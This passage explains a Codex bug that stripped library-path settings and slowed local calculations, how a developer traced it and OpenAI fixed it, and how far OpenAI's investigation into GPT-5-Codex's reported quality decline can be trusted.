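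The investigation missed a bug in the part of Codex that runs on the user's computer. Codex starts other programs to run tests and calculations. Many of these programs load shared code, such as fast maths routines, from separate library files. On some computers, they find those files through a setting called LD_LIBRARY_PATH (DYLD_LIBRARY_PATH on a Mac). If the setting is missing, a program may use a slower library or run on the ordinary processor instead of the GPU, often without an error message.

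Codex had begun to remove such settings as a security measure, since someone could use them to make a program load malicious code. This was part of a wider effort to keep other software from reading or tampering with Codex while it runs, because Codex can hold secrets such as API keys in memory. OpenAI introduced these protections as an option in September 2025, then turned them on in all released versions on September 30. As a result, the programs Codex started also ran without the settings.

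The developer John Zachary Fitch traced the problem to this change. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, he describes testing for it by printing the setting in an ordinary terminal and then from inside Codex. On affected computers, the setting was present in the terminal but empty in Codex. One of his test calculations took about 2.71 seconds with the bug and 0.239 seconds without it, or about 11 times as long with the bug.

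The effect on a whole task would depend on how much calculation it involved. At that rate, a ten-second calculation would take almost two minutes and a five-minute one almost an hour. A slow tool could also change what the model did next, because the tool might exceed a time limit and return a failure message instead of a result. This could explain some of the sessions with growing time limits, but OpenAI published nothing that would confirm or exclude it.

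The bug was hard to notice because Codex removed the settings before its main program and most of its logging had started. The code that removed them was also missing from the debug builds that developers use for testing. OpenAI's *process hardening* (2025) records that an engineer edited the same routine on December 8 to fix a different bug, which also appeared only in release builds. Codex continued to remove the library settings for another month.

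Fitch reported the cause publicly on January 8, 2026, and OpenAI merged a fix by the next day. In the note accompanying the fix, OpenAI cited his report and another one. It acknowledged that users can have good reasons to want these settings passed on, and that removing them can make programs much slower. It said it had introduced the protection as a precaution, without a known security problem. OpenAI credited Fitch in the release notes for version 0.80, which describe the bug as "causing 10x+ performance regressions".

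OpenAI's records therefore confirm the mechanism and the repair. They are weaker evidence for the size of the slowdown, because the release notes refer to Fitch's report and OpenAI may have taken the figure from it. Fitch also estimates that some GPU work became 100 to 300 times slower, but gives no timings for this. The first affected release is also slightly uncertain. Fitch names version 0.43 (October 1), while OpenAI's notes list the change under 0.44, but that list may include changes from the previous version.

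In a longer version of the account, Fitch writes that OpenAI's debugging team investigated for weeks and left without a root cause, and that the bug was the main obstacle to Codex controlling other agents effectively. The records don't support either claim. The team reported finding several causes in one week of concentrated work, and OpenAI's release notes don't mention the bug having that effect on Codex's control of other agents.

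The bug also can't have caused the first complaints, which began around September 15, because OpenAI introduced it about two weeks later. It may have led to more complaints in October. It affected only people whose tools relied on the missing settings, such as some users of scientific software, and nobody has published an estimate of how many people that was.

### How far the verdict holds

OpenAI blamed the reported decline on a combination of smaller faults and changes in behaviour over time, some of them encouraged by new features such as compaction. It found no single large problem that would explain a steady decline.

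The checks make it fairly unlikely that a server cluster, a type of hardware or a recent software version was still making answers much worse for many users in late October. They provide less evidence about September. OpenAI could still run old versions of the command-line program, but it could not have tested any server setting that it had already corrected. The version comparison also started at 0.40, whereas GPT-5-Codex launched with version 0.36, so the comparison included no version from before the complaints.

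The biggest gap in the investigation is that OpenAI describes no test that used the same tasks to compare GPT-5-Codex with the model it replaced, or to compare different snapshots of GPT-5-Codex. The retention analysis included the choice of model, but people may choose different models for different tasks, so differences in retention may reflect the tasks rather than the model. OpenAI had said in September that it would regularly update the GPT-5-Codex snapshot, but its changelog lists no such update before November 6. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the weights stayed the same until then.

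The library-path bug doesn't contradict the investigation's conclusion, because it had a large effect on some users but no visible effect on most. The version tests included releases from before and after the bug appeared, but a test computer that didn't need the missing settings would have run them all normally. A test that checked only whether the code was correct could also have missed a slow calculation. Tracing a complaint to a particular server wouldn't have helped, because the fault was on the user's computer.

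OpenAI chose the tests, ran them and decided what to publish. It had a commercial interest in concluding that its product had not got much worse, although it did publish several unfavourable findings. Outsiders don't have the scores, so they can't check the size of the effects that OpenAI called small. Fitch could trace the library-path bug to a single change because the command-line program is open source, but nobody outside OpenAI can search its servers or weights in the same way.

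The repairs did not settle the question either. Within about two weeks, OpenAI removed flags and hardware, changed compaction, began to fix the sampling bug and updated the model. It published no measurements of quality before and after each step, so even a clear improvement would not show which change had helped. Some complaints in the forum thread date from after the release of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on November 18, since one user mentions that model. They concern a newer model that worked only intermittently, so they are poor evidence of whether the September problems had gone.
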